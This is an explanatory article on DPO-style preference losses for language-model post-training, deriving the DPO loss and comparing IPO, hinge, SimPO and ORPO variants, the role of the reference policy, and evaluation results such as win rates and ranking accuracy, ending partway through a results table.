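# How DPO-style preference losses differ, and what controlled comparisons have found

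## Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. It is used in post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons and then optimise the language model against it. DPO uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the language model with a single loss function, the core of which takes four lines of code.

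DPO took some months to catch on. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that researchers didn't find data and settings that worked until around the autumn of 2023, with open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. Developers still use the method. Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, went through DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and Liquid AI trained its LFM2 model with a length-normalised version. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Dozens of variants have appeared, many of them one-line changes to the loss, and he holds that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. Testing that opinion requires knowing exactly what each variant changes, so this section first explains the original loss and the reasoning behind it.

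### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt x with two answers, one of which an annotator preferred. The usual notation is y_w for the chosen ("winning") answer and y_l for the rejected ("losing") one. The annotator may be a person or a strong language model. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, has about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written replies and a label showing which one a human preferred. UltraFeedback, the first prominent open dataset with labels from a model, helped make DPO popular.

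Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π, because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. The policy produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of its token log-probabilities. Each term in that sum is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

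Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of good example answers one token at a time. Preference training works on whole answers instead, and it also supplies examples of what to avoid, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

To learn from choices one needs an assumption about how choices arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward r(y), and that the probability of one answer beating another is the logistic function of the difference:

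P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to about 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the derivation of DPO relies on this property.

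The model is a convenient simplification, and human preferences do not always fit it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list two violations. Preferences can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different qualities decide different comparisons, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce a cycle. Annotators also differ in their preferences, and pairwise labels alone are not enough to recover that mix.

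### Reward under a KL penalty

Suppose for the moment that the reward is known. The obvious aim would be to maximise it, but the policy that does so without restraint puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt. A learned reward is also reliable only near the kind of text on which it was fitted. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model that usually comes from the SFT stage:

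maximise over π:  average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The factor β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the policy near the reference, while a small β lets it move further to increase reward.

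RLHF optimizes this objective with reinforcement learning, generating answers and scoring them during training. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that much of this optimization can be done with algebra instead.

### Deriving the loss

Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one. Flipping the sign and dividing by β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

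log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β  =  log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The denominator on the right is the reference probability times a factor that grows with the reward. It is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to one over all possible answers. Their actual sum is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

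The quantity to minimise can be written as KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x), where Z(x) does not depend on the policy π. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_opt.

Under this formula, if one answer has a reward 1 higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by exp(1/β). This factor is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

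This solution was already known in 2023. Its drawback is Z(x), a sum over every answer the model could possibly give, which is too expensive even to estimate well. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z(x)

Now the reward is a function of the policy, with the awkward sum still attached. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β · log Z(x) is the same for both answers. It cancels:

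P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β · log( π_opt(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β · log( π_opt(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) )

The last step is ordinary maximum likelihood. Put the trainable policy π in the place of π_opt, and look for the parameters that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. For a single pair the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β · ( log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ) )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Each inner logarithm is a log-ratio, the log-probability of an answer under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. The difference between the two log-ratios is the score gap.

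Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward is equivalent to exactly one that can be written as a log-ratio, provided the reference gives every answer some probability. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

The proof equates DPO with RLHF only at the optimum, and it assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels. A real network trains for a limited time on a limited set of pairs. The loss also has no term that measures the KL divergence, and Raheja and Pochhi note that the constraint holds at the optimal solution but not during training. Much of the disagreement over variants concerns what happens before the policy reaches the optimum.

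### A worked pair

Take a chosen answer of 100 tokens and a rejected answer of 50, partway through training.

| | Tokens | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 100 | −120 | −118 | +2 |
| Rejected answer | 50 | −60 | −61 | −1 |

The policy gives the chosen answer e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability that the reference gives it, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The score gap is 2 − (−1) = 3. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the scaled gap is 0.3 and the loss is −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.554. This is modestly below the starting loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693, which every pair has when the policy and reference are the same model and the gap is 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a scaled gap of 0.3 means that the policy's implied rewards give the annotator's choice a probability of 57%.

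Raising β to 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, would make the scaled gap 1.5 and the loss about 0.201 on the same log-probabilities. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model because a smaller unscaled gap is enough to reach a given preference probability. A probability of 73% requires a gap of 10 at β = 0.1, but only 2 at β = 0.5.

Two oddities in this example matter for later variants. First, the policy still assigns the rejected answer a much higher total log-probability than the chosen one (−61 against −118) because the rejected answer has half as many tokens. Per token, the chosen answer is more probable (−1.18 against −1.22). Second, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −10 for the chosen answer and −13 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.554, although the policy would have made both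 answers much less likely than they were at the start of training.

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient shows how the loss moves the policy. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference policy is frozen, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute a direction:

∇L_DPO = −β · σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) · ( ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) )

Here r̂(y) is the scaled log-ratio, β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), which serves as the implied reward. The bracket on the right raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term in front is a weight between 0 and 1. (The appendix of the paper prints the two answers the wrong way round inside this weight; the formula in its main text is correct.)

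The weight is large when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the score gap grows. It starts at 0.5 for every pair. For the worked pair, it is σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.426. If the gap were 30 instead of 3, the weight would be about 0.047, and the pair would hardly affect training. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the gap would be −3 and the weight 0.574. A pair that contradicts what the policy has learned therefore gets more weight than one that agrees with it, which is desirable if the label is right.

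In this formula, the reference policy affects only the weight on each pair, not the direction of the pair's gradient. The reference policy therefore determines how long a pair keeps changing the policy being trained.

Rafailov and colleagues stress the importance of the weight. They support the point with a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. A model trained this way to summarise forum posts repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this failure to unconstrained minimisation of the rejected answers' log-probability, which has no lower limit.

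The reference model is the SFT model. When there isn't one, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use that instead. Because the reference never changes, Lambert advises computing its log-probabilities once and storing them, which cuts peak memory by about half.

### Four parts that variants change

A designer can change four parts of the loss more or less separately. The first is the function that converts the score gap into a penalty. DPO uses −log σ, but Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), for example, uses a squared error. The second is the score for each answer, which in DPO is a log-ratio to a reference policy. Some methods use a score that needs no reference policy. The third is how the loss treats length. DPO sums over tokens without correcting for length, whereas Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) divides by the number of tokens. The fourth is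 the model of the labels. DPO treats each label as a draw from Bradley–Terry with no annotation errors or ties, while a conservative version allows for a fixed share of swapped labels.

The parts are not fully independent. SimPO changes the score and the treatment of length and also adds a target margin, so a win for SimPO over DPO does not show which change caused it. Published surveys classify the methods differently. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, sort them by data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property, and Raheja and Pochhi sort them by preference model, regularisation and the source of the data. Both schemes also cover data collection, which a comparison of losses has to hold fixed.

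### How researchers measure the results

Researchers use outside tests to check whether answers have improved, because a lower loss does not show this. For open-ended answers, they usually report a win rate, which is how often a strong language model acting as judge picks the model's answer over one from a fixed baseline. Rafailov and colleagues already used GPT-4 as a judge in this way. On summaries, it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another (67% against 65% in the comparison involving DPO). It also favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did, until the researchers added a request for concision to its instructions.

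AlpacaEval 2 corrects for that bias statistically. It has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo both writes the baseline answers and acts as the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily length distorts the raw score. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. With this control, the same model's scores range only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The regression removes the effect of length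 but not other biases, such as a judge's preference for lists.

Arena-Hard uses harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena down to 500, most of them technical. The judge writes its own solution, then grades the model's answer against a baseline's on a five-point scale. It grades each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Among twenty leading models, confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard and 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The rank correlation with human votes was 93.2% for Arena-Hard and 91.9% for AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval correlation is lower than its developers reported, probably because the twenty models are closer in performance.

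Scores are even closer between copies of one base model that differ only in their preference loss. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a plain win rate near 50% can be as large as 1.8 points, and with 500 prompts it can reach about 2.2. A one-point win over DPO in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a variant is better. Sampling settings can also differ between papers. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several DPO variants, sets its own temperature and length limit for AlpacaEval 2, and other papers may use different ones.

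Math benchmarks can be scored without a judge. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems and MATH of competition problems, and both are scored by exact-match accuracy, the share of final answers that match the known solution. Style cannot raise this score, so these benchmarks can reveal damage to a model's reasoning that would not show up in a chat win rate. However, their problems can leak into training data, a risk Li and colleagues warn of for static benchmarks in general.

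## The shape of the loss: logistic, squared and hinge

A designer can keep DPO's score gap and change only the function that converts it into a penalty. DPO's logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero. The squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is lowest at one particular gap and rises on both sides of it. The hinge loss, also used in support vector machines, falls in a straight line until it reaches zero and then stays there.

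### Three curves on one score gap

Write h for the score gap. The losses for a single pair, with their slopes in h, are

Logistic (DPO):  log(1 + e^(−βh)),  slope −β · σ(−βh)

Squared (IPO):  ( h − 1/(2β) )²,  slope 2 · ( h − 1/(2β) )

Hinge:  max(0, 1 − βh),  slope −β while h is below 1/β, and 0 above it

In all three gradients, the slope of the loss multiplies the same difference as in DPO, ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l). The shape of the loss therefore determines only how strongly a pair changes the policy and, for IPO, whether training widens or narrows the gap between log π(y_w) and log π(y_l).

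The table gives each loss at β = 0.1, with its slope in brackets. A negative slope means that training widens the gap.

| Gap h | Logistic | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.854 (−0.057) | 64 (−16) | 1.3 (−0.1) |
| 0 | 0.693 (−0.050) | 25 (−10) | 1.0 (−0.1) |
| 3 | 0.554 (−0.043) | 4 (−4) | 0.7 (−0.1) |
| 8 | 0.371 (−0.031) | 9 (+6) | 0.2 (−0.1) |
| 12 | 0.263 (−0.023) | 49 (+14) | 0 (0) |

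The worked pair from the previous section has a gap of 3. With β = 0.1, IPO's target is 1/(2 · 0.1) = 5, so all three losses widen the gap. At a gap of 8, the logistic and hinge losses still widen it, but IPO shrinks it towards 5 by lowering the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. IPO does this even when the pair is correctly labelled, because this is how it keeps the policy near the reference.

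The sizes of the numbers are not comparable across columns, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes its slopes but not where its minimum lies. Published versions of IPO differ by such a constant. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss as (βh − 1/2)², which has the same target but slopes a hundred times smaller at β = 0.1. A more important difference is that *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses (βh − 1)², which moves the target to 1/β, or 10 in this example, so a gap of 8 would still be too small. A β of 0.1 in the first convention corresponds to 0.2 in this one, so anyone copying a setting from one paper to another needs to check which formula it belongs to.

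The hinge also comes in two versions. The original, from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapts an earlier method called Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) to human preferences:

max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ · log π(y_ref)

The original SLiC loss compares raw log-probabilities and has no reference policy. Its second term is an ordinary supervised loss on a good answer, y_ref, and keeps the model near its starting point. With δ = 1, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the first term for the worked pair is 1 + 118 − 61 = 58, mostly because the chosen answer is longer. Later papers often use the name SLiC for a different loss. In *Cal-DPO* (2024), for example, it means the hinge applied to DPO's gap, as in the table.

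Zhao and colleagues tested their version on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter model and 64,000 human comparisons. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model ranked the fine-tuned model's summaries above human-written ones 45% of the time before preference training and 83% afterwards. The summaries kept getting longer during training without settling, and the researchers used the ranking model to pick a checkpoint. They suspected that the comparisons, which involved other models' answers, were too unlike what their own model wrote. The result shows that a hinge-based method can work, but not what the hinge contributed, since SLiC-HF also changes the score and adds the supervised term. *RePO* (2025) builds a preference loss with the same kink, using the ReLU function, max(0, z).

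### When one answer always wins

IPO came out of a theoretical objection to DPO. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a general objective:

maximise over π:  average of Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that produced the answers in the dataset, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. (Raheja and Pochhi use the name ΨPO for something different, a curve applied to the score gap.) If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

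Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Azar and colleagues consider the case where y always beats y′. The logistic function reaches 1 only at infinity, so the Bradley–Terry model can match this preference only with an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(reward difference / β), which is then infinite for every β, so it gives y′ zero probability however strong the KL penalty is meant to be. The logistic loss correspondingly has a negative slope at every gap, so widening the gap always reduces it.

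This can happen even when people's real preferences are not unanimous. If 80% of people would prefer y, three annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a single annotator will always produce a one-sided record. Many preference datasets have one label per pair, so each pair taken alone meets the condition.

The remedy of Azar and colleagues is to let Ψ be the identity, which gives IPO its name. The reward of an answer is then its average probability of beating an answer from μ. This lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty keeps its hold. The optimal policy satisfies

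h(y, y′) = ( P(y beats μ) − P(y′ beats μ) ) / β

for every two answers, and Azar and colleagues show that fitting h to the recorded labels leads to the same policy. The loss for an ordered pair is (h(y, y′) − I/β)², where I is 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 0 if not. Each recorded pair can enter in both orders. With the chosen answer first it contributes (h − 1/β)², and with the rejected answer first it contributes h². The average of these is (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, which explains IPO's target.

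A small calculation shows how differently the curves treat disagreement. Suppose many annotators label one pair, and the policy can set that pair's gap freely. At β = 0.1 the gaps that minimise the average loss are:

| Share preferring the first answer | Logistic | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 | 10 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 | 10 or more |

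With both the logistic and squared losses, a stronger preference produces a larger gap, but of the two, only the squared loss limits how large the gap can get. IPO, which uses the squared loss, still allows large changes, since a gap of 5 multiplies the reference odds by e⁵ ≈ 148. The hinge loss produces the same gap for a bare majority as for near-unanimity.

This analysis applies to the minimum of the loss, but a training run may stop far from it. The logistic slope shrinks roughly exponentially as the gap grows. With a constant step size and β = 0.1, gradient descent on a single gap would need about 18 times as many steps to reach 60 as to reach 30. Adaptive optimisers enlarge small gradients and may reach it faster, but stopping early still limits the drift, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. Finite capacity also limits the drift, because one network serves every prompt and an update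 that widens one gap may narrow another. The policy therefore can't set each gap freely, although the calculation assumes it can.

Azar and colleagues use a similar point to explain why RLHF suffers less. A reward model trained on one-sided labels should also output infinite rewards, but developers regularise reward models and in practice underfit them. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. Nothing in the logistic loss stops a gap from growing, but how much damage that does in a given run has to be measured.

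### One family of losses

Tang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on IPO, write the loss as f(βh), where f can be any convex function that slopes downwards at zero, so that training begins by favouring the chosen answer. This gives DPO when f is the logistic loss, IPO (in their convention) when f(u) = (u − 1)², and the hinge loss when f(u) = max(0, 1 − u).

Predicting which of two answers an annotator preferred is a binary classification problem, and statisticians have long trained classifiers with smooth or piecewise substitutes for the count of errors. Any substitute that works for a reward model can become a preference loss if the score gap replaces the reward difference. Tang and colleagues add three older losses: the exponential loss e^(−u), the truncated quadratic max(0, 1 − u)², and the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^u)². They list the Savage loss as convex, but it isn't, because it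 stays between 0 and 1. They also extend DPO's equivalence result to any f, without relying on the Bradley–Terry model. The policy that minimises the preference loss is the optimal KL-penalised policy for the reward that minimises the same f.

Near the reference policy, where h is small, a Taylor expansion separates two effects:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · βh + ½ · f″(0) · β²h²

The linear term widens the gap, because f′(0) is negative. The quadratic term penalises a gap in either direction, which keeps the policy near the reference. Their relative strength depends on f″(0)/|f′(0)|, which is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for (u − 1)². Early in training, DPO therefore behaves like the squared loss with β halved. The hinge is linear around zero, so it has no quadratic term to restrain the gap before it reaches 1/β.

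Far from the reference, training depends on the tail of the loss curve. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses slope downwards everywhere, the hinge and truncated quadratic go flat, and the squared loss turns upwards. Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem from the IPO paper. It has three possible answers, a uniform reference policy, and data in which the first answer always beats the other two and the second always beats the third. At β = 1, policies trained with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged on the first answer alone, while policies trained with the other three stayed closer to the reference. For the squared loss, minimising (βh − 1)² on these data gives the answers probabilities of about 56%, 29% and 15%.

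Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions about the data, no loss in a broad family can improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor while leaving it unchanged on prompts where the reference is already ideal. The family contains DPO, IPO and all of Tang and colleagues' convex losses. The gap is zero wherever the policy equals the reference, and for almost any set of labels the loss can be lowered by moving the gap away from zero, whether or not the reference needed changing. How much this matters depends on what counts as ideal. Hu and colleagues mean a policy that reflects the spread of human preferences. For a developer who wants higher reward, moving probability towards the preferred answer on every prompt is the intended effect.

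### Experiments that vary only the curve

Tang and colleagues also compared all six losses in training, using T5 models (older text-to-text models) and the same Reddit summarisation task as Zhao and colleagues. In their first experiment, an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the training pairs and later judged the results, so the same standard applied in training and testing. The policies had only 110 million parameters, according to the paper's appendix. The researchers tried two learning rates and a range of β values that included 0.01 and 100. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and every 2,000 steps they compared the model's summaries for 256 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy.

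All six losses reached a similar best win rate at a similar KL divergence from the starting model. The exponential loss came out slightly ahead, but Tang and colleagues doubt that the lead is significant. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 points.

The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses, and mostly around 10 for the others. The direction of this difference fits the theory, since the logistic loss needs a larger β for the same restraint. Its tenfold size is less certain, because the Taylor expansion suggests a factor of two for the logistic loss, and the paper's separate breakdown of the logistic runs puts their best β near 1. At large fixed values of β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closest to its starting point, the hinge came next, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses allowed the most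 movement. The tails of the losses can explain that order. Curvature at zero can't, because the exponential loss has the same ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| as the squared loss, yet it allowed more movement.

The second experiment used the original human labels and policies of about 700 million parameters. A prompted PaLM 2 model compared 2,000 summaries from each policy with those of the supervised baseline. The choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. Nearly every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and the peaks were again similar. Head-to-head comparisons between the losses at β = 0.1 were mostly even.

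The experiments used small models on a single task and may not have produced the failure that IPO was designed to prevent. Tang and colleagues note that preferences over answers are almost never deterministic in practice, and that losses which keep falling as the margin grows behave reasonably well there. This is compatible with Azar and colleagues' argument, which also covers samples that look deterministic because each pair has only one label. A network can recover some of the disagreement that a single label hides if it generalises across similar pairs rather than memorising them. The experiments also show that comparing DPO and IPO at the same β can mislead, because the strength of regularisation changes along with the loss curve. A difference between them may disappear once β is tuned separately for each.

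### Reducing losses to a canonical form

Different loss curves can give similar results, which suggests that many methods may be the same method in different notation. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, an algorithm for checking whether two losses are equivalent. Opal represents a loss as a basic score for each answer followed by three kinds of operation: adding a term to the score, multiplying the gap between scores by a weight, and passing the gap through a "link" function such as the logistic. A loss is reducible if every added term applies to a single answer, the weights depend only on the prompt, and the link is strictly monotone. For a reducible loss, Opal merges the operations, puts them in a fixed order and shifts the scores so that they sum to zero. Gaikwad counts two losses as equivalent if they end in the same canonical form.

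Twenty-five of the 33 methods reduce to 14 distinct forms. Ten of these methods share DPO's form. SimPO and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) share another, although SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and ORPO uses log-odds. IPO and SLiC-HF have separate forms.

Losses are equivalent here only in the narrow sense that they rank answers in the same order and give every gap the same sign. Gaikwad states that their gradients can differ, that training on them can produce different parameters, and that the analysis concerns objectives rather than training runs. Nearly everything that distinguishes SimPO and ORPO falls under these exceptions.

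ORPO's score is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The score rises with p, so ORPO ranks any two answers as SimPO does, but the gaps between scores differ. If one pair of answers has per-token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has 0.1 and 0.089, SimPO's gap before scaling is about 0.12 for both pairs, while ORPO's is 0.81 for the first and 0.13 for the second. The odds multiply the gradient of log p by 1/(1 − p), which is 10 at p = 0.9 and about 1.1 at p = 0.1, so the same change in log p moves ORPO's score far more when the answer is already likely. SimPO also subtracts a target margin from the scaled gap, which keeps a pair's weight high until the chosen answer leads by that amount. ORPO has no margin, but it adds a supervised term that raises the chosen answer's probability regardless of the gap.

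More basically, ORPO as Gaikwad writes it and SimPO can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, because they treat length differently. Gaikwad's version computes the odds from the probability of the whole answer, while SimPO uses the average log-probability per token. On the worked pair, Gaikwad's version ranks the rejected answer higher (a total log-probability of −61, against −118 for the chosen answer), and SimPO ranks the chosen answer higher (−1.18 per token, against −1.22 for the rejected answer).

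Gaikwad's treatment of the curves has a similar gap, because it requires a strictly monotone link yet classes IPO and SLiC-HF as reducible. IPO's squared loss rises again past its target and SLiC-HF's hinge loss goes flat, so neither is strictly monotone. Gaikwad also puts DPO in the same class as its conservative version, which allows for swapped labels. When every label on a pair favours the same answer, however, the conservative loss is lowest at a finite gap, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Gaikwad recommends choosing among equivalent methods by ease of implementation and numerical stability. That would be poor advice for SimPO and ORPO, which can produce very different updates from the same pair of answers.

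## What the reference policy does, and what happens without it

DPO, IPO and the hinge loss on DPO's gap all use the reference policy in the same way, by subtracting its log-probabilities from the policy's. Regrouping the terms makes the effect easier to see. Write Δ for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, under the policy or under the reference:

Δ_π = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l),  Δ_ref = log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)

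L_DPO = −log σ( β · (Δ_π − Δ_ref) )

### A separate margin for each pair

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* that Δ_ref is a target margin in this form. It stays constant during training but differs from pair to pair, whereas SimPO uses one margin for the whole dataset. If Δ_ref is positive, the policy has to favour the chosen answer more strongly than the reference does before the loss drops below log 2. If Δ_ref is negative, the loss can drop below log 2 while the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

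The worked pair has a negative reference margin, −120 − (−60) = −60, and the policy's own difference is −118 − (−61) = −57. The policy has gained 3 nats (units of natural logarithm) and must gain another 57 before the chosen answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. By then the score gap would be 60, and at β = 0.1 the loss would be −log σ(6) ≈ 0.0025. The pair's gradient weight would also be about 0.0025, some 200 times smaller than at the start of training, so other pairs would dominate the updates long before the order reversed.

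### Ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often this happens. They defined ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They computed it for a range of open models on 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets, once with whole-answer probabilities and once with length-normalised ones. Most preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common datasets.

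A low score alone doesn't show that training failed, because the KL penalty holds even the optimal policy near the reference. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out what perfect optimisation would achieve. If a share a of raters prefers the chosen answer and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimal policy satisfies

log( π_opt(y_w) / π_opt(y_l) ) = Δ_ref + (1/β) · log( a / (1 − a) )

The chosen answer ends up more probable than the rejected one only if the right-hand side is positive. For the worked pair, this requires more than 99.75% of raters to prefer the chosen answer at β = 0.1, but only about 65% at β = 0.01.

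They calculated this idealised accuracy for a range of β values, using recorded rater shares from the AlpacaFarm validation data, and compared the median with each model's actual accuracy. Zephyr 7B DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly on whole-answer probabilities, against an idealised 99%. With length normalisation, the figures were 54% and 98%. Across four models and both measures, the gaps ranged from 19 percentage points (Gemma 7B IT, with length normalisation) to 59 (Llama 2 7B Chat, without it).

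Part of this gap may come from the benchmark. The formula needs the true share of people who prefer an answer, but a few raters cannot give a reliable estimate of it. Where all the recorded raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the share slightly below 1. That still implies very large odds, which pushes the idealised accuracy towards 100%.

Their training runs give more direct evidence. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, three times each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they show in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order. It mostly widened the gap on pairs that the reference already ranked correctly.

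The margin explains why, since Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when that pair's loss is at or below −log σ(−β · Δ_ref). For the worked pair, this threshold is 0.0025 at β = 0.1 but 0.44 at β = 0.01. The hard pairs in their data were also much longer than the easy ones, as expected if differences in whole-answer probability grow with length.

### Whether the order matters for generated text

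A model that ranks a pair wrongly may still write well. The policy in the worked pair gives the two answers probabilities of e⁻¹¹⁸ and e⁻⁶¹, so it will practically never produce either one word for word. Its writing depends on how training changes token probabilities in general. The whole-answer ranking also depends heavily on length, and per token this policy already gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Chen and colleagues caution that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, which limits what the per-token ranking can show.

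Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They tracked it alongside win rate while training Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge 500 answers at a time. The two rose together early on. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, although test loss was still improving. They then trained models with Δ_ref multiplied by different factors between 0 and 2. The two measures moved together when the factor was large and the reference had more influence.

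Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same pattern by varying β. They started from two supervised models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other Tülu 2 7B, and trained each for three epochs on the 64,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, with the supervised model as the reference. They chose checkpoints by validation loss. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the accuracies are from the UltraFeedback validation set.

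| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tülu 2: win rate | Tülu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

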